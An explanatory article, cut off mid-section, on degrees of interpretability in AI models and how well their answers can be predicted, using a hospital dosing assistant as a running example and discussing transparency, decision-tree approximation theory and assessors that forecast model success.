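# Degrees of interpretability and how far a model's behaviour can be predicted across contexts

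## What would it mean to understand a model, or to predict it?

Interpretability is how far, and in which respects, a given audience can understand how an AI model produces its outputs, though researchers disagree about whether it comes in degrees at all. Predictability is a separate property, which is how well somebody can say beforehand what the outputs will be. Both now matter in practice because people rely at work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Even the builders of these models cannot say in general why a model gave one answer and not another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls their inner workings "poorly understood". Anthropic, which develops Claude, says on the front page of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they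 work internally".

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's language-model assistant how much paracetamol to give a patient. Will the assistant recommend an unsafe dose? This question combines several others, which need different evidence.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts that text badly. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. Once training ends, the weights normally stay the same for every user and every question. The activations, which are the numbers the units compute as text passes through the layers, change from question to question.

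A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that one pass through the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and that these probabilities add up to one. A separate step, called sampling, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network then runs again on the longer text. If the text so far is "give the patient", the probabilities might be 0.90 for "500 mg", 0.09 for "1,000 mg" and 0.01 for "5,000 mg" (treating each dose as a single token for simplicity). When a hundred nurses type the same question, about one of them will then read "5,000 mg". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token.

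In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it should always give the same one. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked an open Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the split to the server, which processes users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. That difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When He rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond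 Reproducibility* (2026) examined how the same kind of noise affects token probabilities and found that it hardly changes those near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. The nurse's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

### Every weight in view, and still opaque

In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) released its V4-Pro model under a licence that lets anyone download the weights. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights) and uses 49 billion of them for each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel &amp; Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual accounting, in which each parameter in use requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A single token therefore takes roughly 98 billion operations, plus some extra work that grows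 with the length of the text.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict sense of transparency in which a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A person doing one operation per second would need about 3,100 years to calculate V4-Pro's first token.

Running a model by hand would not by itself explain its output, even with unlimited time. A clerk who finished the calculation would have one token and many intermediate numbers, none of them labelled "this patient has a failing liver". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect each weight and compute with it, but calls its logic "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that in general no translation exists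 that would let a reader see how the parts contribute to the result.

An opaque system is one whose workings its users cannot follow even when they have every weight. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes up a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The same assistant can therefore be opaque to different degrees for a nurse and an engineer, and may be less opaque to an engineer next year.

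The user of an explanation need not be human. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a plan to explain networks in a formal language. These explanations might be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable to people, but an algorithm could use them to work out how the network will behave. Whether that counts as "understanding" is debatable, but it would certainly help with prediction.

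### When a prediction adds something to a run

If the hospital can run the model, it can see how the model answers the nurse's question by running it. A prediction is still useful when it comes before the run, takes less computation, or covers inputs that nobody has run.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes predictors that use only the question from checkers that also use the answer. Checking is easier, but it happens too late to help decide whether to ask the question. For example, a pharmacist can usefully review an assistant's answers before they reach the ward, but only after the assistant has been asked.

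A definition of predictability should account for the resources a predictor can use. Some things look random until someone with more data or a better method finds the pattern, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the average error of the best predictor possible with a given amount of computing, memory and data. With unlimited resources and no randomness, unpredictability falls to zero, because a full copy of the system counts as a predictor. This is correct but of little help to a hospital, because running a full copy takes as much computing as running the system. A 500-token answer from V4-Pro takes about 49 trillion operations, and a forecast that needs as many saves no computing.

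A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different inputs of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any test set, so any claim about how a model behaves on untested inputs is an inference. We can test a random sample and assume that the model behaves similarly on the rest, or deduce something about its behaviour from the structure of the network.

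The Alignment Research Center illustrates the gain with an alarm that fires on an output only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds once in a million inputs, and an analyst can see from the structure that they are independent. The alarm's rate is then one in 10^18. Finding this rate by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if the conditions share a common cause, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the analyst's figure.

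Researchers at the same centre have made this work on a small scale. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. Their method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, made up of the mean, the covariances, and higher-order terms (cumulants) that measure departure from a bell curve. It then works out, layer by layer, how each operation changes that summary. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, the networks had random weights and no training, and their inputs followed a known formula, which nurses' questions do not. The result shows that it is possible to predict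 some networks' average output without running them, but it remains open whether this can be done for a trained language model.

### Four things the hospital might want

The most obvious kind of prediction is about a single answer, such as whether the model will recommend an unsafe dose when this nurse asks this question now. Because the model samples its answers, such a prediction should usually be a probability, and two measures show how good those probabilities are.

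Calibration measures how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If a predictor assigns a 5% risk of an unsafe answer to each of 200 questions, about ten of them should end in one. If forty do, the predictor is badly calibrated. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that the predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two questions led to unsafe answers and had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, while three led to safe answers and had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

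A predictor can do well on one measure and fail on the other. Halving every score changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. If every question gets the hospital's average risk as its score, the predictor is well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the nurse learns nothing specific to her own case.

Even a perfect predictor will have some error when outcomes are random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates the minimum error for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is always 0.7, and its average squared error (the Brier score, where zero is perfect) is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The minimum error would be the same for predicting whether an assistant will give a bad dose if its sampling produces one seven times in ten.

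The hospital's managers may care less about one nurse than about how often the assistant will recommend an unsafe dose over, say, the next million questions. The usual method is to run test questions and count the unsafe answers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that measuring a behaviour with probability p this way may take on the order of 1/p runs. If the assistant recommends an unsafe dose once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions will show no problem 99 times out of 100, but the million real questions will still produce about ten unsafe recommendations.

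We may be able to predict how often a system will succeed without being able to predict whether it will succeed on a given occasion. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of its trips. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so passengers can use a simple formula to decide which trips to avoid. For two of the other cars, no simple formula helps.

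A regulator might ask for a bound that holds over a whole class of inputs rather than a frequency, such as a guarantee that the assistant never recommends more than a stated dose in answer to any question of a stated kind. Even one rare exception would refute such a claim, and passing a million tests does not prove it if the class is larger than that. Proved bounds on large models are hard to get, but the hospital could easily get one for the system around the model. A few lines of ordinary code could block any answer with a single dose above 1,000 mg. As long as the code reads doses correctly, the limit holds whatever the network does. But the code would also allow 1,000 mg for a one-year-old, which is several times too much, so it would not give the hospital the bound on harm it wanted.

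The last thing is justified trust, meaning whether the hospital is entitled to rely on the assistant. That depends on the hospital's reasons, and understanding the mechanism is only one possible reason. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recalls a familiar point from the philosophy of experiment: people can establish trust in a method, such as microscopy, without understanding how it works. A low error rate may not be enough to justify trust, because, as Lipton observes, it matters which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose the assistant errs on 1% of questions. If pharmacists also get those questions wrong, handing over the task adds no errors in expectation, but if any nurse would have got them right, somebody should keep watching the assistant.

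### Context, and what lies outside the test

Context is everything around a request that can change the response, including wording, language, instructions, tools, other agents and apparent stakes. Five phrasings of the paracetamol question, in two languages, with and without access to a drug database, make twenty contexts. An assistant might give an unsafe dose in 1 of 200 answers in one context and 12 of 200 in another, and its overall error rate would then depend on how often nurses use each context.

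An input is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the inputs on which a model was trained or a prediction method was fitted, and out-of-distribution if it is of a different kind. Suppose every patient in the hospital's tests weighed between 70 and 80 kg. A patient of 72 kg is in-distribution, even if no test used exactly that weight. A one-year-old of 10 kg is out. Now suppose that training could have left the assistant with either of two rules, "give 1,000 mg" or "give 15 mg per kilogram, but never more than 1,000 mg". From 70 to 80 kg both rules recommend exactly 1,000 mg, so no test on those patients could tell them apart. At 10 kg they recommend 1,000 mg and 150 mg. (With weights the border is easy to draw. For text, nobody has an agreed ruler.)

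Lipton recounts a real case, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This was accurate in the model's data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have changed that context. Patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

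### Understanding and prediction come apart

Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained in 1687 how the pull of the moon and the sun raises the tides. The makers of the tables had noticed that high water follows the moon's passage by a regular delay, which was enough to predict the tides in a harbour with records. The delay differs from harbour to harbour, so without a theory they could not predict the tides where there were no records.

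Predicting a network's answers well likewise doesn't reveal how it computes them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports ten training runs of a language model that produced comparably accurate networks. These networks used one, two, or at least three attention heads (components that carry information from one place in the text to another) for the same task. Someone who only scored the answers would have had little reason to suspect a difference. This matters to He and colleagues because whether a network is safe, or correctly explained, depends on how it computes as well as on what it outputs.

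It is also possible to understand a system without being able to predict it any faster than by running it. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule, which may fit on a single line. Anyone who knows the rule understands the automaton completely. But if the automaton is computationally irreducible, the only way to learn its state after n steps is to carry out the n steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) reports the physicist Stephen Wolfram's conjecture that most systems are computationally irreducible. It also finds this definition too restrictive if taken literally and looks for a sounder one.

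Chaotic systems add a different difficulty, because they can be hard to predict even when their rules are fully known. One such system takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps. But a mathematician can still prove that, from almost any starting point, the number will be below 0.5 half of the time in the long run, without knowing where it will be at step 1,000.

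## Is interpretability all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

It is natural to think of interpretability as a matter of degree, because most systems fall somewhere between a cellular automaton, whose whole rule anyone can learn, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which nobody can learn in full. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, define interpretability, "very roughly", as the degree to which we understand machine learning algorithms. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a "large spectrum", with simple classical models at the readable end. Researchers have proposed several conflicting accounts of what the degree measures.

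### Three senses of transparency

Lipton calls the strict sense of transparency simulatability, meaning that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this could require understanding the entire model or only following one calculation. The difference matters for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions that end in an answer. A medical decision tree might contain a thousand questions but use only ten of them for any one patient.

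Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning. For example, a branch in a decision tree might depend on whether the patient's blood pressure is above 150. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Each coefficient can be read as the strength of that input's influence, but Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. The coefficient that links flu vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

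Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but no such proof exists for deep neural networks. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is therefore transparent in this sense, although nobody could simulate it or say what its parts mean. For this reason, Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks.

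### How understanding can be partial

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, takes a narrower question, which is how well we can grasp the function from a trained model's inputs to its outputs. He finds that four things make this harder:

- more inputs
- a larger model
- a less linear response to a single input
- more complicated interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the values of others

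Deep networks do badly on all four. The easiest function to grasp is a constant one, which gives every patient the same answer.

Räz doubts that anyone can combine these four dimensions into a single degree of interpretability. For example, even quite small decision trees have interactions between more than two inputs. We can't draw these interactions on a graph, but people follow the trees easily because each step is a simple yes or no. So a model isn't necessarily uninterpretable when more than two inputs interact.

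Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that understanding comes in degrees but explanation does not. They hold that we can already explain a neural network's output, for instance by citing the input and the function the network computes. A longer explanation, in their view, is harder to understand but no less of an explanation. They define interpreting as turning an explanation people cannot follow into one they can.

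An interpretation can be global or local. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. "It returns the number unchanged" is a local interpretation because it covers only positive inputs. It is exact for those inputs, whereas an approximate interpretation would replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. Erasmus and colleagues also distinguish partial interpretations, which keep the outcome being explained but change the steps that lead to it, from total ones, which change every part of the explanation. For example, replacing an unlabelled variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout an explanation of a breast scan is a total interpretation.

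Beisbart and Räz find this separation of interpretation from explanation rather stipulative, since researchers usually want to understand a model, not an explanation of it. The distinctions are useful either way. For example, it isn't obvious whether an exact but local account of how the hospital's assistant doses adults would give a better understanding than a global account of all its dosing that is wrong for one patient in twenty.

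A local account is not always easier to get than a global one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) examines the task of finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a model's answer. For trees and neural networks, finding a set that settles every answer takes less computation than finding one that settles a single answer. The reverse is true for linear models.

Understanding also depends on the audience. Erasmus and colleagues note that someone can understand one of two equivalent explanations and not the other, just as a reader may understand a sentence in English but not its translation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) includes the audience in its definition of interpretability. Suppose somebody translates a model's variables into terms that a pharmacist knows, and she then works out whether each dose is safe. The model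 is completely interpretable to her if she reaches its answer for every possible patient, and partially interpretable if she does so only for some. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call interpretability a spectrum. Checking complete interpretability case by case is impossible because there are too many possible inputs to test.

Beisbart and Räz accept that people care about different aspects of interpretability, but they hold that whether a method has dealt with a given aspect is a matter of fact.

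### Three models in different orders

Suppose the hospital wants a simple model to flag unsafe doses and has three candidates, all built from the same 300 measurements. The small tree has eight leaves, or possible end points, and each patient reaches one of them after three questions. The large tree has 1,000 leaves and, if it is well balanced, takes about ten questions per patient. The linear model multiplies each measurement by its coefficient, adds the results to get a risk score, and flags the dose if the score is above a cutoff.

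| | Small tree | Large tree | Linear model | Easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements in use | at most 7 | up to 300 | 300 | small tree, then the others |
| Parts in the whole model | 15 questions and leaves | 1,999 questions and leaves | 301 numbers | small tree, linear model, large tree |
| Steps for one patient | 3 | 10 | about 600 | small tree, large tree, linear model |
| Response to one measurement | jumps | jumps | straight line | linear model, then the trees |
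| Measurements that interact | up to 3 | up to 10 | none | linear model, small tree, large tree |

The small tree is at least as easy as the large one on every row, so we can call it more interpretable. Whether the large tree is more interpretable than the linear model depends on what we want to know. A nurse checking one patient by hand needs ten steps with the large tree and about 600 with the linear model. A manager who wants to know how body weight affects the risk score can read a single coefficient in the linear model, because the effect is the same for every patient, but might have to look through 999 questions in the large tree. Räz observes that we can infer a linear model's behaviour everywhere from its behaviour at one point, but can't infer anything about a tree's other regions from its behaviour in one.

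The disagreement remains even if a computer does the work. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) count one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. They assume that every input is a yes/no fact. Suppose we want the smallest set of facts about a patient that would determine the flag whatever the other facts were. This is easy for a linear model, because we can take the most influential facts first and stop when the rest can no longer change the result. For trees the problem is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

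Now suppose we know some of the facts and want to count how many ways of filling in the rest would lead to a flag. For trees this is easy, because we can add up the leaves. For linear models it belongs to a class of counting problems that most computer scientists believe are even harder than NP-complete problems. Neural networks are the hardest, or tied for hardest, on both questions. These results describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they don't matter for a tree with eight leaves, which a laptop could handle instantly.

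*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) nevertheless proposes a single scale for all models, called decision complexity, which counts the nodes in a tree or the connections in a neural network. If we treat the linear model as a network without hidden layers, it scores about 300 against the large tree's 1,999, so it counts as simpler. That ranking is right for the manager but wrong for the nurse. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) directly compares only models of the same kind, using non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees, which seems safer.

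### The case for a sharp line

Some people in AI safety think interpretability is all-or-nothing, at least for the question they care about. On their view, we know how a system works only if somebody could write its algorithm by hand. Nobody could write the algorithm a large language model uses to summarise a contract, so by this standard nobody knows how the model does it, however many papers researchers have published about its parts. A merit of this standard is that researchers can't meet it just by collecting facts about a model. A researcher who has found the units that respond to drug names in an AI assistant still cannot write the algorithm it uses to work out doses.

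One objection is that hardly anyone could meet this standard for anything complicated. A mechanic can find and repair a fault in an engine she could not have designed. Neurologists can often predict from the location of a stroke which abilities a patient will lose, although nobody could build a brain. Defenders of the standard can accept the comparison, since people also say we have no idea how the brain works. But "no idea" would then describe both the neurologist and someone who has never heard of neurons, and we would need another term for how much more the neurologist understands.

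The standard is also a matter of degree when we apply it to parts of a model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found that 12 units with 9 connections could do this almost perfectly. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. A programmer could write this algorithm by hand, though not the rest of the model.

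She could also write a program that closes quotations correctly without knowing anything about the network. A clerk who copied out every weight would have written the network's algorithm by hand without understanding it. To exclude these cases, we have to require that the person write the algorithm from an understanding of how it works, but the standard was supposed to define that understanding.

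A more precise boundary comes from learning theory. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a small decision tree can stand in for a complicated yes/no rule, such as a neural network that flags doses. We first fix a set of simple questions that the tree may ask. Its size is its depth, meaning the largest number of questions on any path. The inputs may follow any distribution, so any input may be common or rare. They prove that exactly one of three things is then true:

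1. The rule is not approximable. For some distribution, no tree can get its error rate below a certain level, however deep it is.
2. The rule is approximable but not interpretable. Some tree is accurate enough for any distribution and any error rate above zero, but no formula based on the error rate alone limits the depth for all distributions.
3. The rule is uniformly interpretable. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every error rate.

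They illustrate the three cases with a circle. Suppose the rule is whether a point lies inside a circle of radius 1. If the tree can test only horizontal position, it cannot distinguish the centre from a point two units above it. When half of the data are at each of these points, every such tree is wrong half of the time, which is the first case. If the tree can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can enclose the circle in a polygon that fits as tightly as we like. But as the data get closer to the edge of the circle, the polygon needs more and more sides, without limit, which is the second case. Finally, suppose that no data fall between radius 1 and radius 1.1. An octagon fits around the circle within that gap, so a tree with eight tests can classify every point correctly, which is the third case.

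We might have expected cases in between, where the depth grows slowly or quickly as the permitted error shrinks. To see why there are none, pick a target only slightly better than guessing, such as an error rate of 40%. If some fixed depth reaches this target on every distribution, then a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can get every answer right on any finite sample, and a single deeper tree can carry out the vote. A statistical argument extends this from samples to whole distributions. If no fixed depth reaches the target, then for every depth there is a distribution that defeats it, and a suitable mixture of these distributions defeats any formula for the depth that anyone might propose. (The argument for a fixed depth needs the set of simple questions to be limited in a technical sense, namely to have a finite VC dimension. Without this, the third case allows the depth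 to grow, but no faster than the logarithm of one divided by the error rate.)

This all-or-nothing boundary separates rules with some limit on tree depth from rules without one. The limit could be eight questions or eight million, so a model that has one may still be too large for people to read. The theorem covers yes/no rules, requires the limit to hold for every distribution, and leaves open how to find the tree.

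For language models, the limit exists but is useless. Seventeen yes/no questions can identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000, so 340 can identify any input of twenty tokens. A tree of depth 340 could therefore reproduce any yes/no rule about such inputs, including whether a model's most likely answer is an unsafe dose, but it might need 10^100 leaves. Under the theorem, this tree and the octagon fall into the same case, so the difference between them that matters to a reader must be one of degree.

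### Putting a number on the degree

One way to measure how interpretable a model is would be to fix a level of accuracy and find the smallest description that reaches it. Gao and colleagues did this for 20 simple coding tasks. They removed as many units as they could while keeping the error on each task below a set level, then counted the remaining connections. Models whose weights were mostly zero needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with comparable performance. However, such models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability.

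Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. For example, their circuit for closing quotations has 9 connections and a simplified version of their circuit for counting nested brackets has 4, which makes the bracket circuit look simpler. But the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, while the parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in all. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

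How interpretable a model is also depends on how accurate an explanation we ask for. Erasmus and colleagues report that decision trees trained to imitate useful neural networks tend to become very large. Beisbart and Räz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that a completely correct explanation would just duplicate the model. They suggest that people can still understand a network through a simplified model, as long as they know where the simplified model goes wrong.

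Another measure is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation reproduces. If an explanation implies the model's actual answer to 950 out of 1,000 questions, the share is 95%. This measure can be misleading when one kind of answer is very common. If 99% of the assistant's answers are safe, the explanation "it always gives a safe dose" is right about the safety of 99% of them, but the hospital learns nothing from it about the other 1%.

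An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still not describe how the model produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also follows the model's steps. Testing the steps requires intervening in the network. Gao and colleagues froze every unit outside a circuit at its average value and found that the model could still do the task. When they disabled the circuit and left everything else running, performance fell sharply. They consider this an imperfect test of faithfulness.

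The third measure is how much an explanation improves somebody's predictions. If a nurse predicts 70% of the assistant's answers correctly without an explanation and 90% with it, the gain is 20 percentage points. The same explanation can add at most 5 points for a pharmacist who already predicts 95%. How well people can use a description also depends on its length. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that participants made more mistakes about a model's output as the number of operations grew.

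The same explanation can score near the top on some of these measures and at the bottom on another. "It always gives a safe dose" is very short and reproduces 99% of the behaviour, but it brings no gain to anyone who already knew that the assistant is usually right.

### A threshold for each use

Perhaps interpretability is graded, and how much is enough depends on the use. Räz considers a simpler version, in which a model counts as interpretable if and only if it is interpretable to at least some fixed degree *d*. He objects that this requires both a single degree of interpretability, which is hard to find, and a principled way to choose *d*.

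If each use has its own threshold, nobody has to rank the models by a single overall degree of interpretability. The nurse needs a limit on the number of steps per patient, and the manager needs each measurement to have the same effect everywhere. The large tree may be good enough for the nurse but is not good enough for the manager, and the reverse is true of the linear model.

The threshold need not be arbitrary either, because it can be based on how much error the hospital can accept and who is doing the work. Suppose the nurse makes a mistake in one step out of 100, any mistake spoils the result, and she must be right at least nine times in ten. She can then manage ten steps, because 0.99^10 is about 0.904, but not eleven, because 0.99^11 is about 0.895. The large tree just passes. The linear model fails, because she would complete its 600 steps without a mistake only about once in 400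 attempts. But if a calculator reduces her mistakes to one step in 10,000, she succeeds 94% of the time, and the linear model passes as well.

On this view, the hand-coding standard is a very demanding threshold that suits some purposes. Ruling out harmful behaviour anywhere in a model might require something close to it, because the behaviour could come from a part that nobody has understood. But fixing how a model closes quotations may require understanding only 12 units. The dispute is then about what a particular use requires, which is easier to settle than what understanding is.

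Thresholds that people choose explain most yes/no verdicts about interpretability, but they don't explain the theorem about decision trees, because nobody chooses where its boundary lies. Eight questions are enough if the gap around the circle is 0.1 wide, and 23 are enough if it is 0.01 wide. With no gap, no number of questions is enough for every distribution, so a user who wants a guarantee right up to the edge cannot get one by accepting a larger tree.

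They also require something we can measure. A nurse's steps are easy to count, but there is no agreed measure of how well we understand whether a language model will mislead its users. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question. Even with a good measure, the hospital would have to apply it to the behaviour it cares about. An explanation that accounts for 99% of the assistant's answers but none of its overdoses would pass almost any threshold based on the average, yet be useless for preventing overdoses.

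## How well can an observer predict a model's next answer?

Suppose the hospital wants to predict whether the assistant will answer a nurse's question about paracetamol well. An observer might have only a record of how the assistant did on earlier questions, or also have its explanation of an earlier answer. Forecasts based on records alone have mostly been weak, and they get weaker on new kinds of question, although rating what each question demands improves them. Adding a model's explanations improved predictions considerably in some 2026 studies and not at all in others.

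### Predicting from a record

An assessor is a separate system trained to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. To build one, the hospital would ask pharmacists to mark the assistant's past answers to several thousand questions as right or wrong. A program would then turn each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard statistical method would look for patterns in these numbers that go with wrong answers. The finished assessor takes a new question and outputs a probability that the assistant will answer it correctly. It needs only the question, so the hospital can use it before running the assistant.

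*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor, using 41 models, four kinds of embedding and three statistical methods. The assessors learned from one part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then made predictions about another part. Most did about as well as guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), and only a few came near 0.7.

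People may not do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 forecasting challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people barely beat random guessing when predicting GPT-4's performance.

An assessor predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. Its accuracy alone is a poor basis for ranking, because a model that fails every question is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore score each model together with its assessor, which may reject questions. A hospital using the pair, for example, could send rejected questions to a pharmacist. The hospital chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among the accepted questions, and the pair's score is the share of all questions it can accept within that limit.

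Suppose the assistant would answer 75 of 100 questions correctly and the hospital tolerates a 10% error rate. A perfect assessor could accept the 75 questions that the assistant gets right and 8 that it gets wrong, for a total of 83. An assessor that guesses would leave the error rate at about 25% however many questions it rejected, so the hospital should not rely on it at all. With an assessor between these extremes, the assistant might get 4 of the 40 highest-rated questions wrong, and any longer list would have an error rate above 10%. The assistant and this assessor would together score 40%.

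The best pairs did well when the tolerated error rate was 20%, which is unsurprising because the most accurate model was right 75% of the time on its own. The share of accepted questions dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, and at stricter limits it was close to zero for every assessor, so a hospital that could accept only one bad answer in a thousand would have had to reject nearly everything. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair at a strict limit may not be the best at a looser one.

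Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 5,761 problems, mostly about reasoning. The pairs could accept even fewer questions, and the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BBH. One likely reason is that an embedding captures a question's topic better than its difficulty. An assessor might learn that a model is weak at law, for example, but this wouldn't help with a puzzle about the order of five books on a shelf.

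### Rating what a question demands

We can't tell from an average score which questions are hard. DeepSeek's R1 model solves 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics contest, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use this example to argue for rating each question by what it demands.

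The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a well-known psychology test asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was away. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

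Zhou and colleagues score a model's abilities on the same scales by running it on the rated questions and plotting how often it succeeds at each level of demand. If there were only four scales, for example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. Predictions made from embeddings don't come with such a reason.

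Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although each needs the same arithmetic. A model that gets 98% of single sums right will get all ten right only about 82% of the time, if its errors are independent. Without a separate rating for the amount of work, we might wrongly conclude from the lower score that the model is bad at arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues trained assessors to make forecasts from these ratings and an additional rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Across 15 language models, the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than embeddings or language models fine-tuned for the purpose did. The advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data. This makes sense, because a question's demands can be rated even when there are no past results for that kind of question.

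These assessors predict whether an answer will be right but not what a wrong answer will be. For the nurse, "ask a pharmacist" and "5,000 mg" might both count as failures, though only one is dangerous. The hospital could mark its records for safety instead of correctness, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest extending their benchmark in this way. But if the assistant has recommended an unsafe dose only five times, the assessor will have just five examples of unsafe doses to learn from.

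### Testing an explanation by prediction

A nurse is unlikely to have thousands of marked answers, but she can ask the assistant to explain an answer. If it says it recommended a low dose because the patient has liver disease, she might expect a higher dose for a similar patient with a healthy liver. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question.

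Researchers usually test an observer's predictions in two phases. In the first, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered question. In the second, the observer also sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's real answer to the altered question, even if that answer is wrong.

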